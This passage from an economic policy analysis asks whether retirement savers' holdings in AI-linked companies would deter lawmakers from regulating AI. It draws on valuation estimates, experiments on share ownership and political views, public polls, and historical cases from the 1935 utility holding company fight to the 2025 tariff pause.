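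Without a direct estimate, we can still calculate how much a rule would have to cost companies to reduce their value by a given amount. The clerk's example assumed that a testing requirement would lower the value of the ten largest companies by 10%. If they are worth $24 trillion, or 30 times their yearly profits, they earn $800 billion a year. For their value to fall by 10%, investors would have to expect the rule to reduce those profits by $80 billion every year. Safety tests are unlikely to cost nearly that much. A rule could do so only by keeping profitable products off the market for long periods, which would make it closer to a slowdown.

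### Antitrust cases

The evidence on antitrust is better. The Financial Express, using Reuters figures, reported that Alphabet gained about $210 billion from the Google ruling, while Wealth Professional reported $234 billion. The higher figure fits better with a 9.1% rise in a company worth $2.6 trillion. An analyst quoted by BNN Bloomberg (2025) said that the ruling removed "a significant legal overhang". Lichtenberg (2025) reports another view, that the real cause was the success of Google's competitors in AI, which the judge also emphasised.

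The shares rose 8.5% after the ruling, which did not order a break-up, so the rise is only an indirect measure of what a break-up would have cost investors. If investors had put the chance of a break-up at 30%, the rise implies that a break-up would have left the shares about 28% lower than the actual ruling did. If they had put it at 50%, the shares would have been about 17% lower. Both estimates are rough because the ruling also settled other matters, including whether Google could go on paying Apple.

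A saver aged 55 to 64 with the median balance of $107,269 and a typical mix of investments for her age had about $43,000 in American shares, including roughly $2,000 in Alphabet. The ruling raised the value of her Alphabet shares by about $185. A break-up that cut Alphabet's value by 28% would have cost her about $570, or half a percent of the account. Even if Alphabet had become worthless, she would have lost less than 2% of it. Most antitrust cases concern a single company and so cannot do much damage to a diversified saver.

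Studies of larger samples find smaller effects than the Google ruling suggests:

- Amorim Cabaço and Ravn (2025), in *Antitrust, Market Power, and U.S. Macroeconomic Outcomes*, cover federal cases from the mid-1950s to 2023. Over the 50 to 60 trading days after a case opened, the accused firm lost about 2% on average in merger cases and 1% in others.
- Aguzzoni, Langus and Motta, in *The Effect of EU Antitrust Investigations and Fines on a Firm's Valuation*, put the total cost of EU action at between 3.03% and 4.55% of a firm's value, counting both the surprise inspection and the final decision.
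- Chou and Wang, in *The antitrust crackdown on big tech*, found no significant effect of American or European enforcement on large technology firms, but a substantial one in China. They attribute the difference to long court reviews in the West.

These averages include many cases that ended in a fine or a change of conduct, so they probably understate the effect of a break-up. New competition laws do not necessarily lower share prices. *The Impact of the EU's Digital Markets Act* (Verlooy, Meier and colleagues, 2025) found that markets responded positively when the EU announced its rules for dominant platforms, but the optimism faded once companies began to implement them.

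### A slowdown

No national government appears to have limited the pace of AI development across the industry, so there is no price reaction to measure. The estimate has to come from the way investors value growth. If a share's payments to its owners grow at a steady rate *g*, its price should be

price = *D* / (*r* − *g*)

where *D* is next year's payment and *r* is the yearly return that investors require. With *r* at 9% and *g* at 6%, the share is worth 33 times next year's payment. If a slowdown cuts growth to 5%, it is worth 25 times, a fall of 25%, although next year's payment is the same as before. A company with expected growth of only 2%, such as an electricity supplier, would lose half as much from the same one-point cut. Investors in AI-linked firms have paid mostly for profits that are still to come, which is why a lasting limit on development could hurt them far more than a fine.

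A pause of known length costs savers much less. Suppose profits stay flat for one year and then follow the old path a year late. Receiving the same payments a year later lowers their value by about 8%, but the extra year of payments at the current level offsets nearly three points of this, so the share price falls by about 5.5%. This estimate holds only if investors believe that the pause will end on time and that foreign competitors will not use it to take the market. If they doubt either, they will price the pause more like a permanent cut in growth.

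A limit on building data centres would work faster because it would immediately reduce orders for chips. It would also affect companies outside the technology industry. In ABC News' *How important is AI to the stock market?* (2026), market analyst Ivan Feinseth points out that the gains from AI have spread to the construction firms that build data centres and to their suppliers. He thinks a new measure could reduce the benefits for the wider market. The same article cites an ING estimate that AI investment accounted for about a third of American economic growth in 2026.

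### Could a rule take 15% from an account?

The loss to a saver, as a percentage of her account, is

loss = exposure × fall in AI-linked shares + spillover

where spillover is what she loses because her other assets fall at the same time. Lee's senator has to explain a 15% drop. With no spillover, a saver whose exposure is 21.6% loses that much only if AI-linked shares fall by 69%, compared with about 38% for someone entirely in an S&P 500 fund.

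These numbers depend heavily on how far other shares fall along with AI-linked ones (spillover). The table shows how far AI-linked shares would have to fall to produce a 15% loss at different levels of spillover. It counts only the ten largest companies as AI-linked and assumes bond prices do not change.

| Account | Other shares do not fall | Fall a quarter as much | Fall half as much | Fall equally |
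|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in the S&P 500 | 38% | 27% | 21% | 15% |
| 90% in equities, 60% of them American | 69% | 39% | 27% | 17% |
| Typical saver aged 55–64 | 93% | 52% | 36% | 22% |

No measured effect of a regulation is close to these figures. If EU-style antitrust action cut the share prices of all ten companies by 4.55% at once, with no spillover to other shares, the saver in the middle row would lose about 1%. A lasting slowdown that cut AI-linked shares by 25% would cost her 5.4% without spillover, but 14% if other shares fell half as much. Lee's example is therefore possible if a severe slowdown drags down the rest of the market, but implausible for the antitrust case, privacy law and labour protections she lists.

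Estimates of how far other shares would fall after an AI rule are largely guesswork, because the evidence consists of opinions like Feinseth's. Bonds could soften the loss for older savers if investors moved into them for safety.

A modest rule could set off a crash if AI-linked shares are overpriced and investors are nervous, as a defender of Lee could say, but much of the resulting loss would then come from the overpricing. If the shares would have fallen two years later anyway, the rule would cost savers only what they lose because the fall came earlier. That loss is large for someone who retires within those two years. A thirty-year-old who is still buying shares every month might even gain, because she would buy at lower prices sooner.

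### What index savers get back

Someone who owns the whole market also owns a regulated firm's rivals and customers. Suppose a rule forces Nvidia to charge less for chips, and the company loses $100 billion in market value. If Microsoft, Amazon and other listed customers gain $70 billion as a result, the saver with $43,000 in American shares loses about $72 on Nvidia and gains about $50 on its customers. A rule can in principle move large sums between companies in an index while barely changing the value of what the index's owners hold.

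Italy provided a partial test in 2023, when its data protection authority suddenly banned ChatGPT for four weeks. Bertomeu and colleagues found that Italian firms whose work was most open to the technology did about 9% worse during the ban than less exposed firms, using similar European companies as a comparison. The Italian market as a whole did not change significantly. They suggest this may be because the ban protected large listed companies from smaller private rivals that had been using ChatGPT to catch up. If so, index savers avoided losses partly because the ban hurt businesses outside the index. Most of the Italian firms studied used AI rather than selling it, so a similar ban in a country where AI developers are based could have different effects.

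The Microsoft antitrust case is less reassuring. *DOS Kapital* (Bittlingmayer and Hazlett, 2000) examined 29 reports of federal enforcement action against Microsoft between 1991 and 1997. An index of 159 other computer firms fell by more than $1 billion per report on average, and it rose on eight occasions when enforcement suffered a setback. If Microsoft had been holding its industry back, these firms should have gained from enforcement news. Many of them made products that ran on Microsoft's software, and the study does not cover companies that only bought computers. Still, owning shares in the rest of the industry would have added to a saver's loss. Apple's rise after the Google ruling fits the same pattern, since Google's payments were worth more to Apple than the chance to compete with Google.

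Even when regulation benefits the economy, the benefit may not go to shareholders. Amorim Cabaço and Ravn found that merger cases were associated with higher output, wages and research spending across the economy, while antitrust activity in general lowered company profits. Savers benefit from lower prices and higher wages, but neither raises the value of an index fund. Gains to private companies reach the fund only if those companies later list their shares, and by then early investors have taken much of the increase.

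A safety rule might also prevent a bigger loss. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a serious accident, and the public reaction to it, would take 40% off AI-linked shares. The expected loss is 4%, so a rule that halved the chance would save shareholders an expected 2% and leave them better off if complying cost less than that. Investors who believed these numbers would bid up share prices when the rule passed, so an event study would already include the benefit, and adding it separately would count it twice. But investors may underestimate the danger, and they have little reason to count injuries the companies would never have to pay for.

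## Checking whether owning shares changes votes

An AI rule that lowered the ten largest companies' share prices by 5% would cost the typical saver aged 55 to 64 about $860. That loss may or may not change how she votes. Economists were already studying whether owning shares changes votes in the 1980s and 1990s, when governments sold state companies to millions of small investors.

### Cheap shares for the middle voter

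*Machiavellian Privatization* (Biais and Perotti, 2002) presents the best-known model. In the model, a right-wing government faces an opposition party that promises to redistribute income. Middle-income voters would gain from redistribution, so the government expects to lose. But if it first sells these voters enough shares in a state company, the opposition's policies will lower the value of their shares.

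Suppose redistribution would be worth $600 to a middle-income voter and would cut the company's share price by 20%. If she owns $2,000 of the shares, she loses $400 on them but still gains $200 overall, so she votes for the opposition. If she owns more than $3,000, her loss exceeds her gain, so she votes for the government. At the market price she would buy only $2,000 worth, so the government offers a 25% discount, which tempts her to spend $3,000 on shares worth $4,000. Redistribution would then cost her $800 on her shares, more than the $600 she would gain, so she votes for the government. Because richer investors also want cheap shares, the government has to limit how many each person can buy.

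The strategy fails if inequality is extreme. A voter who would gain $3,000 from redistribution would need more than $15,000 of shares to change her mind. It also fails if the government must first buy off the company's insiders, because that leaves too little for voters.

In an earlier version, *Machiavellian Underpricing* (1998), Biais and Perotti add that a government can give shares away, directly or through pension funds. This solves the problem that an investor who thinks others won't buy will expect the opposition to win and the shares to fall, so she won't buy either. Automatic enrolment in a 401(k) has a similar effect, although workers pay for the shares out of their wages.

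The model supports the constraint argument less when it uses realistic amounts. In the model, the middle voter decides the election, and the middle American family has less than $2,200 in the ten companies' shares. A 5% fall in their price would cost the family at most $110, so it would oppose a safety rule only if it thought the rule was worth less than that. Voters in the model also know what they own and how each party would affect its price.

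Baake and Oechssler (1998), in *Does Rationing of Shares Increase Revenues in Initial Public Offerings?*, apply the same idea to regulation. They assume that a government will regulate a telephone company more gently when more voters own its shares, and they use this to explain why governments sell such shares cheaply and pay small investors a bonus for keeping them. They don't test the assumption, and one of their own examples is evidence against it. More than two million private investors bought shares in Deutsche Telekom in 1996. The next September, the German minister in charge announced lower charges for access to its network than investors had expected, and the share price fell sharply.

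### Two experiments with real shares

Shareholders tend to have different politics from other people. One American survey from the 1990s found that 66% of investors wanted lower taxes on capital gains, compared with 46% of non-investors. Conservatives who supported President George W. Bush's plan to let workers invest part of their Social Security contributions hoped it would create more Republicans. But the survey doesn't show that owning shares changes anybody's politics, because people's politics affect whether they buy shares. *Stock market aversion?* (Kaustia and Torstila, 2011) found that a moderate left-wing voter in Finland was 17–20% less likely to own shares than a moderate right-wing one, after allowing for income, wealth and education.

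*How Markets Shape Values and Political Preferences* (Margalit and Shayo, 2021) gets around this problem by assigning investments to people in England at random. A 2017 draft, *How do Markets Shape Preferences?*, describes the design in detail. In the spring of 2016, 1,560 people each received £50 to invest in three real companies, and they could change the mix every weekend for six weeks. Another 311 did the same with pretend money. A further 312 invested real money in assets tied to the ratings of American baseball teams, and 520 people invested nothing. All of them answered questions about politics before and after the experiment, in what looked like an unrelated survey.

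People assigned real money and real shares moved to the right on questions about inequality, luck and merit, by 11–14% of the gap between the average Labour and Conservative voter. *How financial markets shape social values and political views*, the researchers' own summary on VoxEU, reports that the shift was larger among Labour voters and that most of it remained a year later. The effects of pretend money and baseball assets were smaller and could have been due to chance. The pretend-money group was small, and its result does not differ clearly from the main group's, so this is only weak evidence that people must own real shares for their views to change.

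The results on regulation are weaker. Margalit and Shayo combined answers to four questions about taxing stock market gains, limiting pay in finance, cracking down on tax havens and taxing financial transactions. The investors again moved to the right, but the shift was just short of statistical significance by the usual standard. None of the questions was about safety rules or technology companies. The experiment also had no effect on views about unemployment spending.

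The clearest effect was on support for letting workers invest some of their National Insurance contributions, which pay for the British state pension, in the stock market. At the end of the experiment, investors in real shares were about 7.5 percentage points more likely than the control group to support this. The gap arose because support fell less among investors, from 35.5% to 31.7%, than in the control group, where it fell from 33.7% to 24.2%. The Brexit referendum unsettled the markets during the experiment, and investors seem to have been calmer about the turbulence than the control group.

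Two findings are hard to reconcile with Lee's account, in which voters turn against a rule because they see a loss on their statements. Fifty pounds is too little to give anyone a financial reason to change their politics, and the shift was about the same whether people's investments had gained or lost money.

*Valuing Peace* (Jha and Shayo, 2019) reports an experiment in Israel that measured votes as well as attitudes. Before the 2015 election, the researchers randomly assigned Israeli and Palestinian assets to likely voters and gave them incentives to trade for up to seven weeks. The participants received no political messages, but they became more likely to vote for parties that supported the peace process. Jha and Shayo conclude that the participants did not change their votes for financial gain.

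Owning shares moved people to the right on economic questions in England and to the left on peace and security in Israel. A plausible explanation is that investors come to favour whatever they think is good for the economy. If so, owning shares could either increase or reduce support for regulating AI. Savers who saw a serious AI accident as a threat to the economy might want more safety rules because they owned shares.

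### Finland's telephone shares

Participants in both experiments knew they were in a study, so a series of company conversions in Finland comes closer to ordinary life. In the 1990s, many Finns who wanted a telephone line had to buy a certificate that made them part-owners of the local phone company. In 1998 and 1999, three of the 17 companies owned in this way listed on the stock exchange and turned the certificates into shares. These three companies had more than 400,000 customer-owners, of whom about 120,000 had owned no listed shares before. One certificate became shares worth between €262 and €3,088, depending on the company.

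*Stock Ownership and Political Behavior* (Kaustia, Knüpfer and Torstila, 2013) compared the 1995 and 2003 elections in about 2,300 postcode areas. Where the phone company had converted, the vote for the main right-of-centre party grew by about 8% more than it otherwise would have, on the paper's most cautious estimate. For a party with 12.5% of the vote, that is a gain of about one percentage point. The version published in 2016 puts the increase at 1.7 to 2.7 percentage points.

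The new shareholders had hardly any financial reason to vote differently, because they owned the same companies as before. Their tax position changed slightly, but a one-point cut in the tax rate would have been worth only about 60 cents a year to each. Kaustia and colleagues suggest that people who suddenly owned listed shares paid more attention to the economy and began to think of themselves as investors.

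The estimate looks high, though. Share ownership rose about eight percentage points more in the converting areas than elsewhere, or roughly ten points excluding children. For new shareholders alone to raise the party's vote by 1.7 to 2.7 points, between a sixth and a quarter of them would have had to switch to it. Their relatives may have switched too, and higher turnout may explain part of the gain. Kaustia and colleagues matched the areas with others that had similar incomes, education and earlier voting trends, which helps rule out other causes. But only three companies converted, so anything peculiar to Helsinki, Tampere and central Finland in those years, such as the boom around Nokia, could have affected the result. The large number of postcodes makes the estimate look more precise than it is.

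### Savers who never look

A typical default saver owns real shares but pays little attention to them. None of the experimental groups was in that position. Participants with real shares had to make a choice every weekend or lose a tenth of their money, so they had a reason to pay attention. Those with pretend money also paid attention, but they had no money at stake. The Finns are a closer match, because they became shareholders without choosing to, and at least three-quarters of them still had the shares three years later. But they owned shares in a company they knew from their phone bills and could look up the share price, whereas a default saver holds shares through a target-date fund.

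Little direct evidence exists on what savers know. FitzGerald writes that most index fund investors have no idea how much of their balance depends on AI, which is probably true, but he cites no survey. No published poll seems to have asked 401(k) savers to estimate their exposure. Studies of online accounts have found that investors check their balances less often after the market falls, which economists call the ostrich effect. This makes it less likely that savers will notice a loss immediately. Many people also ignore investments even when given a reason to look. In the English experiment, 28% of those assigned to invest never made a choice, although most of them had £50 to gain.

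If attention is what changes people's politics, the effect should be weakest among default savers and strongest among people who pick their own funds. Some conservative supporters of the "investor class" idea noticed something similar. The journalist Ramesh Ponnuru wrote in 2004 that owners of individual stocks were more conservative than people who owned only a 401(k). This may again be because conservatives are more likely to buy stocks. But the pattern supports the suspicion that the savers who could punish a senator are mostly the wealthier ones who chose their investments.

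Supporters of the constraint argument can reasonably reply that savers don't have to check for themselves, because an opponent could advertise that the senator's vote had cost the average account in the state $860. Nobody has measured how well such an advertisement would work.

### What the polls asked

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly and under stricter rules. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found in February that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said too fast and 8% too slow in a September poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. Democrats were more worried than Republicans (76% to 54%). In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania,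 65% said that the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, including majorities of both parties.

Support for stopping development depends more on the wording. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, found that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers prove that AI is safe. In the CNBC survey, 52% supported a pause that would last only until Congress acted. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

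These questions don't mention any tradeoffs, so a respondent can say that AI is moving too fast without considering what a slower pace would do to her pension. In the AP-NORC poll, about 80% said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that most also gave high importance to economic growth, but the poll didn't ask them to choose between the two.

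Two other polls did name a cost, and large majorities or pluralities still preferred caution:

- Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports on a Fox News poll that offered registered voters a careful approach, to manage the risks, or a rapid one, to stay ahead of countries like China. About 80% chose the careful approach.
- Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 59% wanted strict regulation because of AI's potential risks, while 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation.

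Support for regulation therefore persists even when the country stands to lose something. These polls don't show whether it would persist if respondents stood to lose money themselves, because few people think of innovation or competition with China as their own money. Many may not expect a personal loss. An earlier CBS News poll found that many Americans, across income and education levels, thought AI would hurt the economy, and people who believe that have no obvious reason to think a slowdown would hurt their savings. However, *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports on a survey of more than 7,300 adults in which people expected AI to increase economic growth but not jobs. They might be easier to persuade that a slowdown would have a financial cost.

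Separate results for shareholders would help, but pollsters rarely report them. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), for example, breaks its results down by party, age and use of AI. Age is a rough substitute for share ownership, since older people own more shares. In the Fox News poll, majorities in every group chose the careful approach. Even a clear gap between old and young would be hard to interpret, because older voters are also more likely to be Republicans, who worry less about the pace of AI.

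The English experiment gives a rough idea of how much difference share ownership might make. It moved people by up to 14% of the distance between the main parties. The American parties are 22 points apart on the AP-NORC question, and 14% of that is about three points. If every American had received the full effect, 61% instead of 64% would have said that AI was developing too fast. This estimate applies a British result to an American question that wasn't in the experiment, so the true effect could easily be twice as large or zero. Even if it were twice as large, a clear majority would still have said that AI was developing too fast.

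Majority support for a rule in a poll may not reassure a senator, because many supporters don't care about the rule enough to change their vote. Suppose that 64% of voters favour a rule and 3% of them would switch to a senator who backed it. The other 36% oppose it, and 8% of them would stop voting for her because of losses in their retirement accounts. She would gain 1.9% of the electorate and lose 2.9%, a net loss of about one percentage point. In a close race, that could be enough to stop her from backing the rule. Pollsters rarely ask whether people would change their vote over AI, so their results can't rule this out.

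### The experiment that is missing

Researchers don't seem to have published a survey experiment in which they told savers what an AI rule would cost their own accounts and then asked whether they supported the rule. Asking people whether a loss would change their minds would be no use. Margalit and Shayo describe research by Jason Barabas, who found that Americans' support for investing Social Security money in shares rose and fell with the stock market. Yet when pollsters asked people whether a weak market would affect their view, most said no.

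A better design would ask people about their retirement balance and funds, then show each of them one version of the same AI safety bill, chosen at random:

- the bill alone;
- the bill, with a statement that analysts expect it to lower AI shares by 5%;
- the bill and the statement, with an estimate of the respondent's own loss in dollars;
- all of this, with an estimate of how much the bill would reduce the risk of a serious accident.

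Respondents to the survey would say whether they supported the bill and whether they would vote against a senator who supported it. Each version would need about 1,500 respondents to detect a five-point difference reliably, or 6,000 in all. The survey would have to oversample savers with large balances, because a normal sample would include too few of them to study separately.

The constraint argument predicts that support for regulation will fall when people see their own loss, and fall furthest among those who lose most. If it falls just as far among people who lose $40 as among those who lose $4,000, respondents are probably reacting to bad economic news rather than to the damage to their savings. It would also suggest this if the general statement about AI shares had the same effect as the personal figure. If support recovers once people read about the accident risk, Lee is right that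 much of the problem is that savers can see the loss but not the gain.

The result would be an upper limit for most default savers, since normally nobody calculates their loss and shows it to them. A second survey a month later would show how quickly they forget. Researchers could also ask congressional staff to guess the results, to see whether the staff overestimate savers' anger.

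## Looking at what governments did when small savers stood to lose

A survey experiment would show how savers respond to a hypothetical bill, while past cases show what officials did when savers' money was really at risk. For each case, it helps to ask how many people held the shares, what they heard about their likely losses, what the government did, and how the shareholders fared afterwards.

### The utility holding companies, 1935

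In the 1920s most American electricity companies belonged to holding companies, firms whose main business was owning controlling stakes in other firms. By the end of the decade, nine of them controlled utilities that produced 75% of the country's power, according to a HistoryNet article adapted from John A. Riggs's book *High Tension*. Holding companies often owned other holding companies, and one group had ten layers.

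Each layer borrowed money, which made its shares riskier. For example, a local company might earn $100 and owe $60 of it to lenders, leaving $40 for the holding company that owns its shares. If the holding company owes $24 to its own lenders, its shareholders get $16. If the local company's earnings then fall 10%, to $90, the holding company receives $30 and its shareholders get $6, a drop of more than 60%.

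Something like this happened to the American utility industry in the Depression. Hanrahan (1949) points out in *Section 11 and a Strong Utility Industry* that the industry's net operating revenues stayed only moderately below their best levels of the 1920s. Yet 128 companies went bankrupt, entered receivership or asked their creditors for more time. The collapse of Samuel Insull's group alone wiped out the holdings of 600,000 shareholders and 500,000 bondholders, according to *From Insull to Enron* (2005). Even if nobody held both shares and bonds, these investors came from fewer than one in 25 American households. There seems to be no reliable count of everyone who owned utility securities.

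In February 1935, President Roosevelt's allies introduced the Public Utility Holding Company Act. Its most disputed clause would have allowed the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), starting in 1938, to eliminate any holding company that controlled more than one geographically connected system. Opponents called this clause the "death sentence".

The companies told their investors to expect ruin. Georgia Power's newsletter predicted that the holding companies would fail quickly and the local companies beneath them would fail slowly. Time magazine described newspaper advertisements headed "LAST CHANCE!", which urged investors to save their money from Roosevelt by wiring their representatives. *New Deal Mass Surveillance* (Beito, 2018) reports that congressional offices had received more than 800,000 letters and telegrams against the bill by the end of June.

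Roosevelt had already answered the charge in March. In his *Message to Congress Recommending Regulation of Public Utility Holding Companies*, he accused the companies of using investors' own money to frighten them, and promised that the bill would "not destroy a penny of actual value" in the electricity businesses. That promise covered only "actual" value. Federal investigators had examined 18 holding company groups and found that they had overstated their assets by nearly $1.5 billion, so part of the value savers feared losing had never existed.

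The campaign worked at first. In the Senate, an amendment to remove the death sentence failed by one vote, with support from 28 Democrats, 20 of them normally loyal to the New Deal. The House then rejected the clause by 246 votes to 146. Roosevelt had wanted a recorded vote so that he could reward supporters and punish opponents, but the chairman of the Rules Committee allowed only a count of members as they walked past. The lack of a record complicates the idea that members feared angry savers, because those who voted against the clause to please shareholders back home had no official proof to show them. It also protected members from the president at least as much as from shareholders.

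A Pennsylvania congressman received more than 800 telegrams from the small town of Warren and noticed that nearly three-quarters of the senders had names from the early part of the alphabet. Many of the supposed senders denied having written. A Senate committee under Hugo Black found that a salesman at the local office of Associated Gas & Electric, a holding company, had produced the telegrams. The company had also paid messengers three cents for each signature they collected. An encyclopedia entry, *Public Utilities Holding Company Act*, reports that Black's committee traced more than 14,000 telegrams to eleven places and found that lobbyists had paid for nearly all of the messages.

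Wendell Willkie, who ran the holding company Commonwealth & Southern, replied that the fakes were a tiny fraction of shareholders' protests. He had a point, since 14,000 is less than 2% of 800,000. Many shareholders probably were frightened, although the companies had frightened them and told them where to write. Black's methods were also open to criticism. His committee obtained the tax returns of opponents who could not have had any part in the fake telegrams, and Beito thinks it plausible that its staff went through about five million private messages. Still, the scandal helped to discredit the campaign, and in August the House passed a compromise by 219 votes to 142, according to HistoryNet. The compromise allowed a holding company to keep a second system if that system could not survive economically by itself and was not too large or scattered. No operating utility could have more than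 two layers of holding companies above it.

The softened law did most of what the original bill was meant to do, but slowly. The companies challenged it in court, the SEC did not start breaking up the large groups until 1940, and the Supreme Court upheld the break-up powers only in 1946. Between 1938 and 1950, holding companies had to dispose of 759 subsidiaries. More than 40% of the firms in the sample used in *Organizational Form and Firm Performance* (Pérez-González, 2015) became independent.

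### Did the utility investors lose?

Investors in 1935 expected to lose money from the Public Utility Holding Company Act. *The Public Utility Pyramids* (Mahoney 2012) is an event study of the bill's progress through Congress. Shares in both the top holding companies and their subsidiaries fell on news that made the law more likely and rose on news that made it less likely. The fall in the subsidiaries' shares is more surprising because the law's supporters claimed it would free these companies from exploitation.

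Nine years later, the SEC (1944) said in its annual report that fears of hardship for investors had been "unfounded". Southern Colorado Power's preferred shares, which have first claim on dividends, rose from $32 before the company filed its reorganisation plan to $70 after a court approved it. United Gas Improvement's ordinary shares rose from about $4 to more than $9 as the company prepared to give its investors shares in two large electricity companies. Hanrahan, then the SEC's chairman, told the industry in 1949 that prices had usually risen after the announcement of a major plan.

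The SEC was defending its own work and chose its own examples. The American stock market also rose strongly from the spring of 1942, which would have helped these companies under any law. But the SEC's explanation for the gains is reasonable. Holding company shares sold for much less than the underlying assets were worth, and a break-up gave investors those assets directly. The SEC generally told a company what it had to achieve and let it choose the method, which reduced the risk of forced sales at low prices.

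These two accounts are compatible. Mahoney measured what investors expected in 1935, while the SEC described prices years later, after a long period of uncertainty that may have lowered them. People who held on until their company filed a plan often recovered a good deal. Those who sold out of fear in 1935 probably fared worst, and the companies' advertisements had helped to frighten them.

The Act was severe, and Congress passed it after savers had heard for months that it would ruin them. This is a serious problem for the strong version of the constraint argument. But the circumstances were unusual. Democrats had just enlarged their majorities in both houses, the industry was in disgrace, and many savers had already lost their money, which was among the reasons for the law. When a crash comes before a rule, concern for investors can push lawmakers to act instead of holding them back.

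The weak version fits the evidence better. Loyal Democrats broke with the president, the clause became milder, and enforcement took more than a decade. Savers may have contributed to all three, but the fight gives little support to Lee's idea that firms get such protection without lobbying. The utilities had to tell their shareholders what to fear and whom to write to, and they spent heavily doing it.

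### Dividing AT&T

The American Telephone and Telegraph Company was the standard example of a safe share for ordinary people. *The Divestiture of American Telephone and Telegraph Company* (Gilroy, 1983), a report for Congress on what the break-up would mean for investors, gives the number of shareholders as 3.2 million. That was about one in 50 American adults, far fewer than have a retirement account today. But these people knew what they owned, because their names were on the company's books and it paid them dividends. Together they held more than 950 million shares, an average of about 300 each, worth around $18,000 at late-1983 prices.

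The Justice Department filed an antitrust suit against AT&T in November 1974. According to the website History of Computer Communications, AT&T's leader, John deButts, wrote to shareholders that the company had broken no law, that the suit was against the public interest and that AT&T would fight it to the end. The financial world's first reactions were also mostly negative. A department spokesperson admitted that winning might not lower telephone charges, but said the government had to enforce the law.

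AT&T planned to contest the suit's legality, delay it, and ask Congress for help. A bill that would have protected its monopoly attracted many sponsors in 1976 but never passed. In January 1982 the company settled and agreed to give up its 22 local telephone companies, which became seven regional ones on 1 January 1984. It kept its long-distance network and equipment business.

Anyone who owned 200 AT&T shares kept all of them and received 20 shares in each of the seven regional companies. Holders of 10 to 499 shares received a card on which they could ask to sell some of the new shares or swap them for others, for a fee of 25 cents a share. About 600,000 people held fewer than ten shares, worth less than about $600. They kept those shares and received cash instead of shares in the regional companies.

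An old AT&T share had traded at around $60, and a new one cost less than $20 because it no longer included the local companies. A holder who looked only at the price in the newspaper would have thought she had lost two-thirds of her money, when most of it was now in seven other companies. Those companies beat the wider stock market over the rest of the 1980s. The break-up was not the only reason, since falling interest rates also made steady dividends more attractive. But there is no sign of the disaster that shareholders had reason to fear in 1974.

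AT&T's break-up shows that a government can act against a company with millions of small shareholders. It is weaker evidence that a government would impose a rule that lowers the value of their shares. AT&T agreed to the terms, presumably because its managers preferred them to the likely alternative. Shareholders who receive stock in the separated companies can also end up about as well off as before, whereas a limit on selling AI models would lower profits and give shareholders nothing in return.

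Nobody in Congress had to vote for the break-up either. An appointed official at the Justice Department negotiated it, and a judge with life tenure approved it. The same would largely be true of Lee's first example, an antitrust case that splits up Alphabet. Her senator might complain or try to change the law, but would not decide the case. If savers do restrain officials, the effect should be weakest on prosecutors and judges.

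### The bank rescue vote of 2008

By 2008 about half of American families owned shares, mostly through retirement plans and funds. In a televised address on 24 September, President George W. Bush asked the country to support a $700 billion rescue of the banks. He warned that without it the stock market would fall further and shrink people's retirement accounts.

Five days later the House rejected the bill by 228 votes to 205. Constituents had been calling their representatives for days, mostly to oppose it, because they saw it as a gift to the bankers who had caused the crisis. The members most at risk of losing their seats were the most likely to vote against it. The election forecaster Nate Silver counted 38 incumbents in competitive races, of whom 30 voted against the bill and eight for it. The other members split almost evenly, with 197 in favour and 198 against.

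The S&P 500 fell 8.8% that day. Someone with $50,000 in a retirement plan, 60% of it in American shares, lost about $2,600. Offices on Capitol Hill then began to hear from people worried about their savings as well as people angry with the banks. The Senate passed a revised bill on 1 October, and the House approved it on 3 October by 263 votes to 171, with 58 more votes in favour than four days earlier.

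This is the best example of falling share prices changing what legislators did, and those legislators were five weeks from an election. But the bill had changed too. The Senate had raised the limit on federal deposit insurance from $100,000 to $250,000 and added more than $100 billion in tax breaks, including some that particular members wanted. Lending between banks had also seized up, and local employers were telling their representatives that they might not be able to borrow enough to pay their staff. Members who switched their votes could have done so because of retirement accounts, payrolls, the tax breaks or all three.

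On Monday, the president's prediction that savers would lose money did not persuade the House. By Friday's vote, savers could look up their losses. Legislators voting on an AI safety bill would be in the same position as the House on Monday, with only a forecast of losses to go on.

Stockholders got little immediate relief from the reversal. The S&P 500 fell again on the day the rescue passed, lost another 18% over the following week, and did not hit bottom until March 2009. The rescue may well have prevented something worse, but a legislator who changed her vote to protect her constituents' balances had no gains to point to by election day.

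### The tariff pause of April 2025

On 2 April 2025, President Donald Trump announced tariffs on imports from nearly every country. The S&P 500 fell 12% in four trading days. A saver aged 55 to 64 with the median balance and a typical mix of investments lost about $5,200, six times what she would lose if an AI rule cut the value of the ten largest companies by 5%. The fall made headlines, and Trump compared the tariffs to medicine that people sometimes have to take.

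On 9 April 2025, President Trump suspended his higher country-specific tariffs for 90 days for every country except China, whose tariff he raised. The S&P 500 rose 9.5% that day. By 2 May it was above its level before the tariffs were announced on 2 April, so savers who had kept their money in a fund tracking the index had recovered their losses.

The timing of the retreat suggests that the fall in the bond market prompted it more than savers' losses did, which makes it weaker evidence of savers' power. Shares fell most on 3 and 4 April, but Trump did not change course. Over the next few days investors began selling American government bonds, which they usually buy when shares fall. The interest rate on ten-year government debt rose from about 4% to 4.5%. Such a fast rise makes mortgages and the government's own borrowing more expensive, and it raised fears that large investment funds would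 have to sell in a hurry. Trump told reporters afterwards that he had been watching the bond market and had seen people "getting a little queasy".

The two explanations are hard to separate, because the bond sell-off followed the fall in shares, and officials may have worried about the combination. Business leaders were also publicly warning of a recession, and the treasury secretary said the pause had been part of the negotiating plan. A 10% fall in shares was probably not enough to change the policy within two days, and the bond sell-off probably made some difference.

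Congress did less than the president. On the day of the pause, the House adopted a procedural rule that prevented its members from forcing a vote on the tariffs until the end of September. At the end of April, a resolution to cancel the tariffs failed in the Senate in a 49–49 tie. Most Republicans stayed loyal to their party's president, although their constituents' retirement accounts had just fallen by more than any likely AI rule would cost them. Supporters of the constraint argument can reply that prices had recovered by late April and the pressure had eased, but the House adopted its rule before anyone could count on a recovery.

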